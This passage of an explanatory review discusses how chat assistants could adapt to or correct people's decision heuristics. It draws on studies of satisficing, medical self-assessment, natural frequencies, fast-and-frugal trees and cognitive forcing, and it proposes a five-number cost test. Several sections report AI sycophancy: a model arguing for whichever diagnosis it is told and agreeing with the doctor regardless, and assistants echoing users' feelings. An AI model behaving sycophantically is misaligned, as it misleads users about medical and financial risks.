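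People reached a decision in 72.6% of the conversations. They satisficed in 41.9% and maximised, comparing options to find the best, in 15.7%. The remaining 42.4% were mixed or unclear. Satisficing was much more common than maximising where people clearly used one method, but the study doesn't show that most people satisfice. Of the utterances that supplied or asked for information, 55.1% drew on the speakers' own preferences and experience and 14.4% on outside sources such as reviews.

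Of 5,785 responses, only 1.9% were explicit rejections of a suggestion. Another 22.5% were indirect rejections, such as proposing something else, and 15.6% were attempts to put the decision off.

The researchers also counted how often each heuristic appeared in conversations that ended with a decision and in ones that did not. They call this the success ratio.

| Heuristic | Share of 3,416 coded uses | Success ratio | Uses in conversations that reached a decision |
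|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminating options by attribute | 1.6% | 6.86 to 1 | 87% |
| Reciprocity (returning a favour) | 3.1% | 4.10 to 1 | 80% |
| Meeting every minimum standard | 2.4% | 3.26 to 1 | 77% |
| Likability | 11.5% | 3.08 to 1 | 75% |
| Most important attribute | 18.2% | 2.75 to 1 | 73% |
| Meeting at least one standard | 10.3% | 2.73 to 1 | 73% |
| Affect (how an option feels) | 46.2% | 2.59 to 1 | 72% |
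| *Average* | | 2.43 to 1 | 71% |
| Social proof (what others do) | 7.1% | 2.17 to 1 | 68% |
| Availability (what comes to mind) | 27.5% | 1.53 to 1 | 60% |
| Authority | 0.9% | 1.38 to 1 | 58% |

The figures only partly support Kang and colleagues' conclusion that the heuristics people use most are poor at settling a decision and that the best ones are rare. Affect, the most common heuristic, did slightly better than average. Elimination did best, but it was used only about 55 times, roughly 48 in conversations that reached a decision and 7 in ones that didn't. This also doesn't show that elimination brings about decisions, since people may start ruling things out only when they are already close to one.

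In this study, "success" means that the speakers reached a decision, whether or not it was a good one. Two friends who quickly agree on a bad restaurant count as a success, while sensibly postponing a trip until they know their holiday dates would count as a failure. The conversations were also between people, who often had to eat the meal or take the trip together. Kang and colleagues argue that the findings should carry over to assistants, because satisficing comes from the limits of an individual mind and because people treat talking machines as social partners. Both points are plausible, but the study included no conversations with an assistant to test them.

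### Four proposals for assistants

Kang and colleagues draw four design proposals from these results. One is that an assistant should prompt people's memories, for example by asking about a similar experience they enjoyed, instead of asking for a price range and a location. This makes sense for dinner, because a person's past meals are the best evidence of her taste, but less sense for dishwashers, since she may have owned only two. Friends chat about lunch without looking anything up, but that doesn't show that looking things up is useless. Many people open an assistant because they don't know enough themselves.

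The proposal to treat hesitation or a change of subject as a possible "no" has better support, since indirect rejections outnumbered explicit ones by more than eleven to one. The ratio could be quite different in a chat with an assistant, because people may be blunter with software than with friends, whose feelings they want to spare. An assistant should also check its guess. If a user responds to flat D by asking about parking, the assistant should ask "Shall I keep D on the list?", because silently dropping D could cost her the flat she was about to choose.

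They also suggest showing options in pairs instead of long lists. Speakers in the study often did this, and framed almost half of all suggestions to narrow the options, as in "pizza or pasta?". A pair is easy to compare, and if the assistant picks two flats that the user's likely rules would rank differently, it can also learn from her answer how she is choosing. But the choice of pair matters, because a user who sees only A and B will not ask about D. A satisficer who was content with A also now has to make a comparison she didn't want.

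The most ambitious proposal is for the assistant to change its behaviour during the conversation. It would start by reflecting the user's feelings and memories back to her, then propose exclusions once she seemed tired or stuck, such as dropping every flat beyond a certain distance. This could well help someone who is going round in circles. But when no flat meets every requirement, the order of the exclusions determines which flat is left, as the example without D showed. The assistant should therefore ask which requirement she would give up last instead of setting the order itself. Reflecting her feelings back also comes close to sycophancy, particularly if she is excited about a flat she can't afford.

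### Assistants built around simple rules

Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, built an agent that uses simple heuristics itself to work out what a person means. It helps in a simulated home with 66 objects, where a user may say only "switch it on". A logic program removes everything that cannot be switched on. The agent then scores each remaining object on three cues, with weights learned from earlier sessions. In one example the formula is

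score = 0.40 × fit with the last action + 0.45 × fit with the user's habits + 0.15 × recent use

The user has just had a book put on the table, and her history shows she tends to want a light on after handling something to read. The lamp scores 0.42 and the television 0.24. The lamp's score is 75% higher, so the agent switches on the lamp. If it had been less than 25% higher, the agent would have asked her.

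Over 3,000 ambiguous commands, the agent picked the right object 62.7% of the time when it had to choose, compared with 30.9% to 35.9% for GPT-5.1 with the same history. When both were allowed to ask questions, the agent asked on 26.6% of commands and GPT-5.1 on about 46%. The agent was still right more often when it answered.

Most of the gain came from describing objects by features they share, rather than from the simple formula. A habit with lamps then also applies to a chandelier. When Fu and Sridharan kept the three cues but recorded habits separately for each object, accuracy fell to 25.7%, below GPT-5.1. The test also favoured a system that relies on habits, because the researchers wrote the sessions themselves from five people's descriptions of their routines and gave each user consistent preferences.

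The most useful result for other assistants is that the agent's accuracy dropped to 16.0% when it used another person's history, below the 26.4% it reached with no history. An assistant that is unsure whose habits it has learned, perhaps because a family shares one account, may do better to ignore those habits and ask the user.

An assistant can also support a user's search without guessing her rule. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) tested an assistant that summarised the notes people took while comparing two options. It gave either a "gist" summary, which stated the main point of the comparison, or a "verbatim" summary, which kept the details. In the main experiment, 54 people uncovered facts one at a time, losing 3 points for each, and earned 50 points for choosing the better option.

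People chose more accurately with the summaries, especially when important and trivial facts came in random order. In that case, the gist worked better than the details. But people also looked at more facts. By the researchers' estimates, the assistant added about nine facts per decision, which lost people 28 points, and raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points, which gained them only 9. Small bonuses for spotting the most important facts could have made up some of the difference. The two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in how well they helped people stop searching at a sensible point. For a satisficer choosing lunch, this kind of help could easily take more time than the better choice is worth.

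### When people and chatbots decide together

Medical self-assessment has right answers and high stakes, and it shows how much can go wrong when people consult a capable model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios. They had to say what kind of care each scenario called for, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions they had in mind. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

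| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did no worse than the chatbot users at choosing the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, largely because people had not told them enough. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain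 haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Even when the models suggested the right condition, many users did not pick it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so whatever rule users applied to choose among the suggestions was little better than picking at random. One user said that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

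Bean and colleagues collected the data in autumn 2024, and today's models are much stronger and may also ask better questions. But the old models could already give the right answer about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap. The developers could not have found the gap by simulation either. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to real people's.

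People with some training can do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Training may not explain all of the difference from the Oxford results, because the tasks also differed, but medical students know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions don't fit.

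Changing how the model reasons brings smaller gains. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) tested ten ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.2, on 45 descriptions of real patients. In one prompt, they told the models to reason as experienced people do under uncertainty, by recognising a familiar pattern and then imagining how the obvious action would turn out. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.6%. In cases where the patient could safely stay at home, it rose from 13.4% to 29.8%, but the models still sent most of these patients to a professional. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, too few to show that the new prompt is safe, and no users took part.

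A user who asks an assistant about her symptoms probably won't say how she decides which ones to mention or how she chooses among its suggestions, so the assistant has to allow for both rules. Like a doctor, it can ask about symptoms she hasn't mentioned that would change its advice. It can also end with what she should do and how soon, instead of a list of possible illnesses, so that she doesn't have to choose.

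## Helping a user judge better without replacing the judgment

An assistant that tells a patient what to do and how soon helps her today, but it doesn't make her better at understanding her next test result. It could instead help her judge for herself, for example by presenting the facts more clearly or teaching her a better rule. This takes more of her time than an instruction does, so it has to be worth the effort to her.

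### Boosts and nudges

In 2017, Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff defined a boost as an intervention that works by "fostering existing competences or developing new ones". The person must be able to see its purpose and can accept or decline it. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2025) contrast boosts with nudges, which change what people do by changing how a choice is laid out, without much altering the cost of any option. For example, a canteen might put fruit at eye level.

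An assistant nudges a buyer when it lists the most efficient dishwasher first because many buyers take the first one. Showing her how to turn the figure on an energy label into a yearly cost is instead a boost, which she can ignore if she only cares about noise. An assistant can't avoid nudging altogether, since every list has to start with something.

A boost works only if the person is able and willing to learn the skill. Herzog and Hertwig consider nudging questionable when people's goals are unknown, conflicting or very different, when the nudge works only if people don't notice it, when the designer of the choice may not be benevolent, or when the aim is lasting change. Several of these conditions apply to chat assistants, which seldom have full information about a user's goals and whose developers may sell advertising.

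Hertwig helped to invent boosting, so this checklist's preference for it is unsurprising. A nudge requires no effort from a tired buyer who wants a decent machine by Friday, and she may prefer a sensible first suggestion to a lesson about energy labels. Herzog and Hertwig cite a pooled analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for unpublished studies, but they accept that default options have robust effects. They also acknowledge that very few studies have examined the long-term effects of boosts.

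A short-term boost, such as a clear chart, helps a person only while they can see it, whereas a long-term boost teaches them a skill they can use without help. Both kinds can help people understand medical test results.

### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

Suppose a woman has had a positive mammogram and asks an assistant how likely it is that she has breast cancer. Among women like her who attend screening, 1% have it. The test detects 90% of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9% of women without cancer. By Bayes' rule, her chance is

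0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

The assistant can give the same facts as natural frequencies, the counts of people from a single group that Cosmides and Tooby also used:

- Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 9 of them test positive.
- Of the other 990 women, 89 also test positive.

So 98 women test positive, and 9 of them, or about 9%, have cancer. She no longer has to account for the rarity of the disease separately, because the counts already reflect it.

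McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, why, and for whom are natural frequency formats most effective*, pooled 90 comparisons of the two formats from 30 papers. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report the pooled shares of people who solved such problems:

| | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
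| Text only | 4% | 24% |
| With a visual aid | 26% | 47% |

Stating a problem in natural frequencies multiplies the success rate by six, but three quarters of people still fail if they aren't also shown a picture. The results also depend on who takes part. Medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* solved 45% of problems with natural frequencies and 7% with percentages. Even with natural frequencies, only 14% to 17% of answers were right in the three studies reported in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*.

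One reason for the failures is that many participants turned the counts back into probabilities and then got lost in the calculation, as Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. An assistant can prevent this by completing the calculation itself. The studies tested whether people could work out the answer themselves, so 24% probably understates how many would understand "9 of these 98 women have cancer" when they read it.

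A picture helps further and can save time. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, people who solved a problem from percentages in a text typically needed about ten minutes, while those who solved it from a tree diagram of natural frequencies needed about three. The share of correct answers rose from 6% with the text to 60% with the tree. In another study, which Fenwick and colleagues describe, most fourth-grade children found the exact answer using rows of icons.

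Researchers disagree about why this works. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that the human mind evolved to deal with counts of events. Their critics say that counts help because they make it obvious which group is part of which, and that other formats could do this too. In one result that supports the critics, advanced medical students worked with diagrams that already contained all the numbers they needed, and solved 73% of problems when one kind of diagram showed probabilities and 80% when it showed natural frequencies. An assistant doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a diagram of counts should help under either explanation.

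The choice of format can also steer people. In 1995 a British committee on drug safety warned that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis. Many women rejected the pill, and England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year. The risk had gone from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Both descriptions are accurate, but a woman who hears only that the risk doubled cannot tell how small it still is.

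### Whether the skill lasts

People can also learn to convert percentages into counts themselves. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught this to one group in less than two hours and taught another to put the percentages into Bayes' formula. Fenwick and colleagues report that both groups got almost no answers right before the training. Right after it, the first group got 75% to 90% right and the second about 60%. Five weeks later, the first group had kept its skill, while the second had dropped to about 20%.

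People trained in the formula didn't always lose the skill, however. When the researchers offered them a bonus for doing well later, they still got about 70% right, and interviews showed that some had practised. Motivation may matter as much as the format. Few users of a chat assistant have a comparable reason to practise, and someone who gets one puzzling test result in ten years may be better off asking the assistant again.

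A user's prior knowledge matters too. In the trial reported in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, South Korean medical students watched a 15-minute video teaching one of the two methods. Fenwick and colleagues report that accuracy reached about 86% with both. Students new to the subject gained more from natural frequencies, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. Before explaining a problem, an assistant could ask which method the user has learned.

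Boosts can also widen the gap between people. In a trial with 515 law and medical students, those who were already better at mathematics gained more from most of the courses. But one type of diagram, the double tree, helped students at every level of mathematical ability, so developers can reduce the problem by choosing such an aid and testing it on people who find numbers hard.

### Giving the user a better simple rule

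If a user's own rule is poor, an assistant can offer her another that is just as short. A fast-and-frugal tree is a series of questions in which at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. The rule for heart-attack patients that begins with blood pressure has this form. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, describe software that builds such trees from data, and give this one for sorting patients by their risk of heart disease:

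1. Does a scan of blood flow to the heart show a defect? If so, the risk is high. If not, go on.
2. Does the patient have chest pain? If so, the risk is low. If not, go on.
3. Does an X-ray test colour any of the major blood vessels? If so, the risk is high. If not, it is low.

The second step seems counterintuitive, but the patients without pain may have come for tests because of some other worrying sign. Nobody with chest pain should apply this tree at home, because it describes patients in one data set who had already had a normal scan. An assistant that passes on a tree has to say whom it applies to.

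Two numbers describe how well a tree works. The hit rate is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. A designer can trade more false alarms for more hits, or the reverse, by changing where the tree stops. If the early questions can end only in "high risk", the tree will catch more sick people and raise more false alarms. Phillips and colleagues give the example of airport security, which should accept many false alarms because each leads to only 30 minutes of extra searching, while a miss could kill people. The assistant should ask the user which mistake is worse, because the answer depends on her goals.

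Wegwarth, Balzer and colleagues (2026), in *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, built trees to predict delirium, a sudden state of confusion, after surgery. They used the records of 61,150 patients at a Berlin hospital, 9% of whom showed signs of it in the recovery room. One tree, for use before the operation, uses the patient's age, general physical condition and whether the operation is on the bones, joints or muscles. It reaches a decision after 1.5 questions on average. The other tree uses age, existing illnesses and how long the anaesthetic lasted.

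| | Before surgery | With the length of the anaesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 32% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 34% |
| Flagged, of 90 patients with delirium | 29 | 50 |
| Flagged, of 910 patients without it | 137 | 309 |
| Share of flagged patients who have delirium | 17% | 14% |

The last three rows apply the rates to 1,000 patients. The first tree misses two thirds of the cases, but a patient it flags is almost twice as likely as the average patient to become delirious. That could help a ward with too few nurses decide whom to watch.

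The trees also seemed to beat regression and machine-learning methods on new patients. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of unaffected patients they don't flag, was about 60%, against 50% to 52% for the others. But the comparison favours the trees, because the researchers set them to maximise balanced accuracy, while the regression seems to have used a cut-off that doesn't suit a rare condition. It flagged almost nobody and caught only 3% of cases.

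An older decision tree for delirium, built from carefully collected research data, did no better than chance on the hospital's records, with a balanced accuracy of 49%. Some of its cues were missing from the records, and the researchers had to reconstruct them from diagnosis and surgery codes. New cut-offs raised the balanced accuracy to 54%. An assistant that finds a good tree in a journal therefore can't assume the tree will work for a user who has different information.

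Algorithms can also search data for short checklists. Herzog and Hertwig describe one that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. The checklist uses tallying with a threshold: it predicts a return if at least three of six statements are true. One statement is that the patient had another admission in the past year. On new cases, the checklist was wrong 34% of the time, compared with 33% for a regularised regression and 37% for a much more complex model.

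Such figures hold only if people apply the rule correctly. Falk Lieder's research group has tested whether they can, using software that finds good decision strategies and turns them into step-by-step instructions. In an experiment the group published in 2022, the instructions helped people do better at planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage.

Simple rules written by people can work in everyday life too. In a trial with owners of very small businesses, trainers taught one group rules of thumb, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers and writing an IOU whenever money moves between them. Another group took a conventional accounting course. The rules of thumb improved the owners' financial practices substantially more than the course did. A shop owner who asks an assistant to explain double-entry bookkeeping may benefit more from the two-drawer rule, as long as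 the assistant still answers her question.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Sometimes a user already has a good enough rule and would do better by thinking before she accepts an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, is the best-known early test of this with AI advice. Its "cognitive forcing" designs required people to decide before they saw the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when the advice simply came with an explanation. But they rated the most effective designs lowest, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

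Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, tried a gentler version with ChatGPT. They gave 130 people in the UK two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 seems right at first. Participants with access to ChatGPT could click on three ready-made questions, and its replies were always correct.

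| Group | Correct answers | Questions to ChatGPT per person |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 33% | |
| Assistant available at once | 49% | 0.63 |
| Own answer first, then the assistant | 67% | 1.33 |

People in the third group could skip the first step, but almost nobody did. Their first answers were right 38% of the time, so most of their advantage came after they got access to ChatGPT.

The 18-point gap between the two groups with an assistant is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is 2 to 34 points) because each person solved only two puzzles. One group may have scored higher because it consulted the assistant more. The 41 people who had the assistant from the start asked it only 26 questions, so at least 15 of them never used it. Those who answered first asked twice as many per person, perhaps because trying the puzzle had made them less sure of themselves. ChatGPT was always right,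 so anything that made people consult it more would have raised their scores.

The experiment therefore shows that deciding first can make people use good advice more. To find out whether it also makes them reject bad advice more often, which was the original purpose of forcing, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with an assistant that is sometimes wrong.

They would also have to measure how much time users lose. If an assistant makes someone wait 20 seconds before each of 30 answers a day, she loses ten minutes, mostly on questions about recipes and train times. The delay makes more sense for questions where a first guess is often wrong and a mistake is expensive, such as which loan is cheaper.

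People may mind a delay less if they have chosen it. Herzog and Hertwig describe an app called one sec that makes users pause for a few seconds before opening apps they want to use less. After six weeks, people were opening those apps 57% less often and were more satisfied with the time they spent on social media. Herzog and Hertwig call this self-nudging, because the person who designs the nudge is also the one it affects. Similarly, a user could tell her assistant to ask for her own estimate first whenever she brings up money or health. The assistant's software should then keep the estimate out of the model's prompt, just as it could leave out a buyer's preference.

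### Rules for checking the assistant

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose self-nudges of this kind for the four points where a user could interrupt a gradual drift in what she believes and does. Most are if-then rules that specify what to notice and how to respond.

| When | What to notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before a conversation | The task could have real consequences | Decide whether the assistant is to be a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and plan to consult an independent source |
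| During it | She feels very sure, or the answer reads unusually smoothly | Ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in another style, and compare her reactions |
| Over days or weeks | She keeps rephrasing the same question | Pause, or ask for alternatives and for reasons why her way of seeing the matter might mislead her |
| Before acting | Checking feels unnecessary | Make an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and wait before a major decision |

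Lopez-Lopez and colleagues did not test any of these rules on people who use chatbots, but research on other subjects supports some of them. The advice to consult an independent source resembles lateral reading, in which a person leaves an unfamiliar website to find out what others say about it. Professional fact-checkers do this, and Herzog and Hertwig list training in it as an effective boost against misinformation.

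Experiments on people's own estimates give some support to asking for a counterargument. Herzog and Hertwig had participants answer factual questions, consider how they might be wrong, and answer again. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) reports that combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as when people just answered twice.

Hills asked ChatGPT-4o "could you be wrong?" after it had answered his questions. When he asked about the theory that too much choice makes it harder to choose, the model explained the effect and gave evidence for it. It didn't mention that the effect is disputed until he asked the follow-up question. A review of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero. The model also answered a question about a disease of an invented organ, and described the disease as apparently fictional only when Hills asked whether it could be wrong.

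He ran each test more than ten times with similar results, but the first answer in each of his examples was flawed. A model will probably find an objection to a correct answer too. If the buyer asks for the best case against a good dishwasher, she will get one, and she still has to decide whether it matters. The question is most useful when the answer includes something she can look up, like the review of 50 experiments.

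The idea of asking for another style fits experimental findings on fluency and length. If a user believes four paragraphs about a machine but doubts the same claims in a bare list, the prose was part of what persuaded her. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues offer no evidence that users would notice the difference or act on it.

Several of the rules also depend on her noticing a feeling, such as certainty, that she may have no reason to question. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. She could more easily follow a rule tied to something visible, such as making one outside check before spending more than £200 or changing a medicine. She could also put a request for objections into the assistant's permanent instructions, so she doesn't have to remember it. But the same system would then produce both the answer and the objection, so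 this can't replace an outside check.

Such rules can also give developers an excuse. Herzog and Hertwig warn that companies like to present the harm they cause as a failure of individual skill. Credit card companies, for example, have promoted financial education in schools, which critics see as a way of avoiding regulation. A developer could similarly publish advice on asking for counterarguments and leave a sycophantic model as it is. Users would then have to correct for the sycophancy in every conversation, when the developer could have fixed it once.

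### Skill or trust

Suppose the woman with the positive mammogram now says that her chance of having cancer is about 9%. She may have understood the counts, or she may just believe the assistant. Her answer is the same either way, and today's assistants are persuasive enough that the second explanation is plausible.

Researchers could test whether a user has learned the method or just trusts the assistant by giving her the figures for a different disease a month later and asking her to work out the chance on her own. If the assistant was meant to provide a long-term boost, she should still be able to do it. They could also plant a mistake in the assistant's explanation, such as dividing the 9 women by all 990 without cancer. Someone who has learned the method should object, while someone who just trusts the assistant will probably accept the much more comforting figure of 1%.

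Natural frequencies are fairly safe in this respect because the user can see all the numbers she needs and check the arithmetic, for example that 9 and 89 make 98. She still has to trust the original figures, but the assistant can link to their source.

A fast-and-frugal tree is easy to follow, but users can't tell from its questions whether they are the right ones, and a persuasive assistant could make a bad tree sound as sensible as a good one. An assistant that offers a tree should therefore say which patients the tree was tested on and give its hit and false-alarm rates. A family that uses the delirium tree before a grandfather's operation needs to know that the tree misses two cases in three.

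## How a system could decide whether to adapt or correct

A family that knows how often the delirium tree misses a case can judge how far to rely on it. Similarly, an assistant needs to know how often a user's rule fails, and how often its own answers are wrong, before it decides whether to adapt to the rule or correct it.

### A test with five numbers

The following test combines these figures. It is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented.

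- u is the chance that the user's rule gives the right answer to this kind of question.
- s is the chance that the assistant's answer is right.
- r is the chance that the user takes up the assistant's answer.
- L is the stakes, meaning what a wrong answer costs her.
- c is the cost of intervening, including her time and patience.

If the assistant adapts, the user is right with probability u. If it intervenes, she is right with probability rs + (1 − r)u. The difference is r(s − u), so the assistant should correct her when

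r(s − u)L > c

Suppose a bad dishwasher costs the buyer £100, and reading a full comparison takes time and patience worth £8 to her. After checking repair records, the assistant is right 85% of the time, and she follows its advice 60% of the time.

| Her rule | u | Gain from intervening | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the brand | 0.75 | 0.6 × 0.10 × £100 = £6 | £8 | Adapt |
| Buy the first machine the assistant names | 0.55 | 0.6 × 0.30 × £100 = £18 | £8 | Intervene |

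The second rule relies on a cue that the assistant supplies, the order of machines in a quick list. A machine may come first only because people discuss it a lot, so the rule does little better than chance.

Small errors can change the decision. If her brand rule were right 70% of the time instead of 75%, the gain would be £9 and the assistant should intervene.

The test also assumes that she pays the £8 every time, even when the comparison only confirms her choice. An assistant could instead compare the machines without telling her and speak up only if it disagrees. If its mistakes are unrelated to hers, the two will disagree on 130 of 400 such purchases. The assistant will be right in 85 of those cases and she will be right in 45. Speaking up is worth about £18 per disagreement, so it pays even though her brand rule is fairly good.

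The assistant could also intervene without correcting, by telling the buyer who takes the first name that the order of its list means nothing. If this uses up £1 worth of her patience and 80% of such buyers go back to the brand, the gain is 0.8 × 0.20 × £100 = £16. Subtracting that £1 leaves £15, against £10 for the full comparison.

### When the assistant is persuasive and wrong

An assistant that overestimates s will correct people it should have left alone, and a persuasive assistant is more likely to make this mistake. In the next table, the assistant believes it is right about this kind of machine 85% of the time, but it is actually right 60% of the time. The buyer's brand rule is right 75% of the time.

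| | She follows 60% of advice | She follows 90% of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gain the assistant expects | £6 | £9 |
| Decision, if intervening costs £8 | Adapt | Correct |
| True gain from correcting, before the cost | −£9 | −£13.50 |

The less persuasive assistant leaves her alone, while the more persuasive one goes ahead and does more damage than the other would have done.

She would lose less if she rejected wrong advice more often than right advice. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema and colleagues, 2025) explains why she may not. People easily spot nonsense about subjects they know well but tend to miss a model's mistakes about unfamiliar ones, because the answers are coherent and well written. A user would already have to know the answer to be sure of catching a mistake, so r can stay high when the assistant is wrong.

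An explanation may not help her either. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, had GPT-4o, an older model, read 100 reports on lung scans, half of them from patients with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. When asked to explain a given diagnosis, the model could often argue for either one from the same evidence. For one report, it described a small gap in the image of an artery as "indicative of a pulmonary embolism" when told the diagnosis was positive, but wrote that the gap might not be enough for a definite diagnosis when told it was negative. A patient who saw only one of these explanations would have little reason to doubt it.

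The model's accuracy also depended on whether the prompt asked for a prediction, a verdict on another AI's prediction or a second opinion on a doctor's. Across these roles, it found between 80% and 94% of the clots. In six of the 100 cases, it agreed with the doctor whichever diagnosis the prompt reported. A developer therefore has to measure s under the conditions in which people will use the assistant, including when they state their own opinion.

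The best evidence for s would be past cases in which the assistant and a user disagreed and the correct answer later became known. If there are few such cases, the assistant can work out how far off its estimate of s could be before the decision changes. Correcting the buyer who takes the first name is still worthwhile if the assistant is right only 69% of the time, so that decision is fairly safe. A designer could also fix r at a modest value in the test, so that becoming more persuasive never gives an assistant more reason to intervene.

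### Making the user think, or sparing her the effort

Users who think corrections through may reject more of the wrong ones. In the example with 130 disagreements, a buyer who accepts 60% of all corrections gains 51 right answers and loses 27, which is worth an average of £6 per purchase across all 400 purchases. If she still accepts 60% of the right corrections but only 20% of the wrong ones, she loses 9 right answers instead of 27, and the average gain rises to £10.50.

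Chappidi and colleagues reviewed 113 papers on decisions that people make with language models and found 17 roles that researchers give the models. Some roles make thinking easier. A "user aligner", for instance, fits its answer to the user's preferences. Other roles make the user do more of the thinking. An "implicit reasoner" points out what to consider but withholds its own answer. Only two of the papers used this role. In one of them, by Bo and colleagues, the extra work led a disproportionate number of people to ignore the advice, which reduces r to zero for both good and bad advice.

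Chappidi and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the situation and the user. They cite evidence that doctors who receive too many alerts stop paying attention to them, and a study in which making people think first may have increased their reliance on the machine.

A system could use the test to estimate when the effort is worthwhile. A doctor with the patient in the room knows things the model doesn't, so she may catch its mistakes if she has to form her own view first. A buyer who has never owned a dishwasher knows little that would help her catch them. Making her think for five minutes would mostly add to c, and the assistant would help her more by linking to the repair records.

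### Four questions in order

An assistant will rarely have all five numbers. It can ask itself four questions instead, and stop at the first one that settles what to do:

1. Is there a right answer? If the choice is a matter of taste, u and s have no meaning, so the assistant should check the facts and adapt.
2. Does the cue come from the world or from the assistant? If the user relies on the assistant's wording, agreement or choice of names, it should tell her how little that cue is worth and offer one from outside the conversation.
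3. Will she find out in time if she is wrong? If so, it can adapt, because she can put the mistake right and learn how good her rule is.
4. How large is the harm, and can she reverse it? If it is small or easy to reverse, the assistant can adapt. Otherwise it should correct her if it has good evidence that its answer is better.

These questions form a fast-and-frugal tree and, like any such tree, need testing on real cases. The words "in time" matter in the third question because even quick feedback can come too late to be useful. Someone who eats a wild mushroom soon finds out whether it was poisonous, but only after she has eaten it.

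Suppose a user wants a cheap restaurant for dinner and will take the first decent one the assistant names. This is mostly a matter of taste, so the assistant adapts. It checks that the kitchen is open tonight and lists the place that best meets her standards first, because she will probably choose it. If she mentions a nut allergy, the assistant has to go through the questions again, because whether a kitchen can safely cook for her is a question of fact and a mistake could kill her.

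Another user is choosing between two index funds that copy the same market index, such as the shares of a country's 500 largest companies, and she picks the one she has heard of. How much risk to take is her decision. But the two funds hold the same shares, so the one with the lower fee will almost certainly leave her with more money. Her cue, a familiar name, comes from the world, probably from advertisements. Feedback will hardly help, because she will never see what the other fund would have earned her, and the market's ups and downs will hide the effect of the fee.

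The harm is larger than the small difference in fees suggests. If she invests £20,000 for 20 years and the shares return 5% a year, a fee of 0.6% leaves her about £4,700 worse off than a fee of 0.1%. If the more famous fund is the cheaper one only half the time, the assistant is right 99% of the time and she follows 60% of its advice, correcting her is worth about £1,400 on average. Reading a sentence that gives the two fees takes her almost no effort.

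A third user has had a tight feeling in her chest since yesterday. She plans to wait because the assistant sounded sure then that it was a pulled muscle. The assistant should intervene because there is a right answer and she is relying on the assistant's own confidence as her cue. The last two questions make this urgent, since she may find out too late and the harm could be permanent. The assistant should briefly tell her to get emergency help now.

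This case also exposes a flaw in the five-number test, which treats every mistake as equally serious. Suppose she is 98% likely to be right about the muscle, and that a missed heart attack counts as a loss of 10,000 and an unnecessary trip to hospital as a loss of 100. The average loss from waiting is then 0.02 × 10,000 = 200, about twice the loss from going. Under the original test, a rule that is right 98% of the time would hardly ever need correcting.

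This doesn't mean an assistant should send everyone with a headache to hospital. Passerini and colleagues warn that overly critical feedback can make people disregard a system even when it is right. If needless warnings lower r from 0.6 to 0.5, a later correction is worth £15 instead of £18. The system should count that loss in the cost of each needless warning.

### Whether anyone can find the right rule

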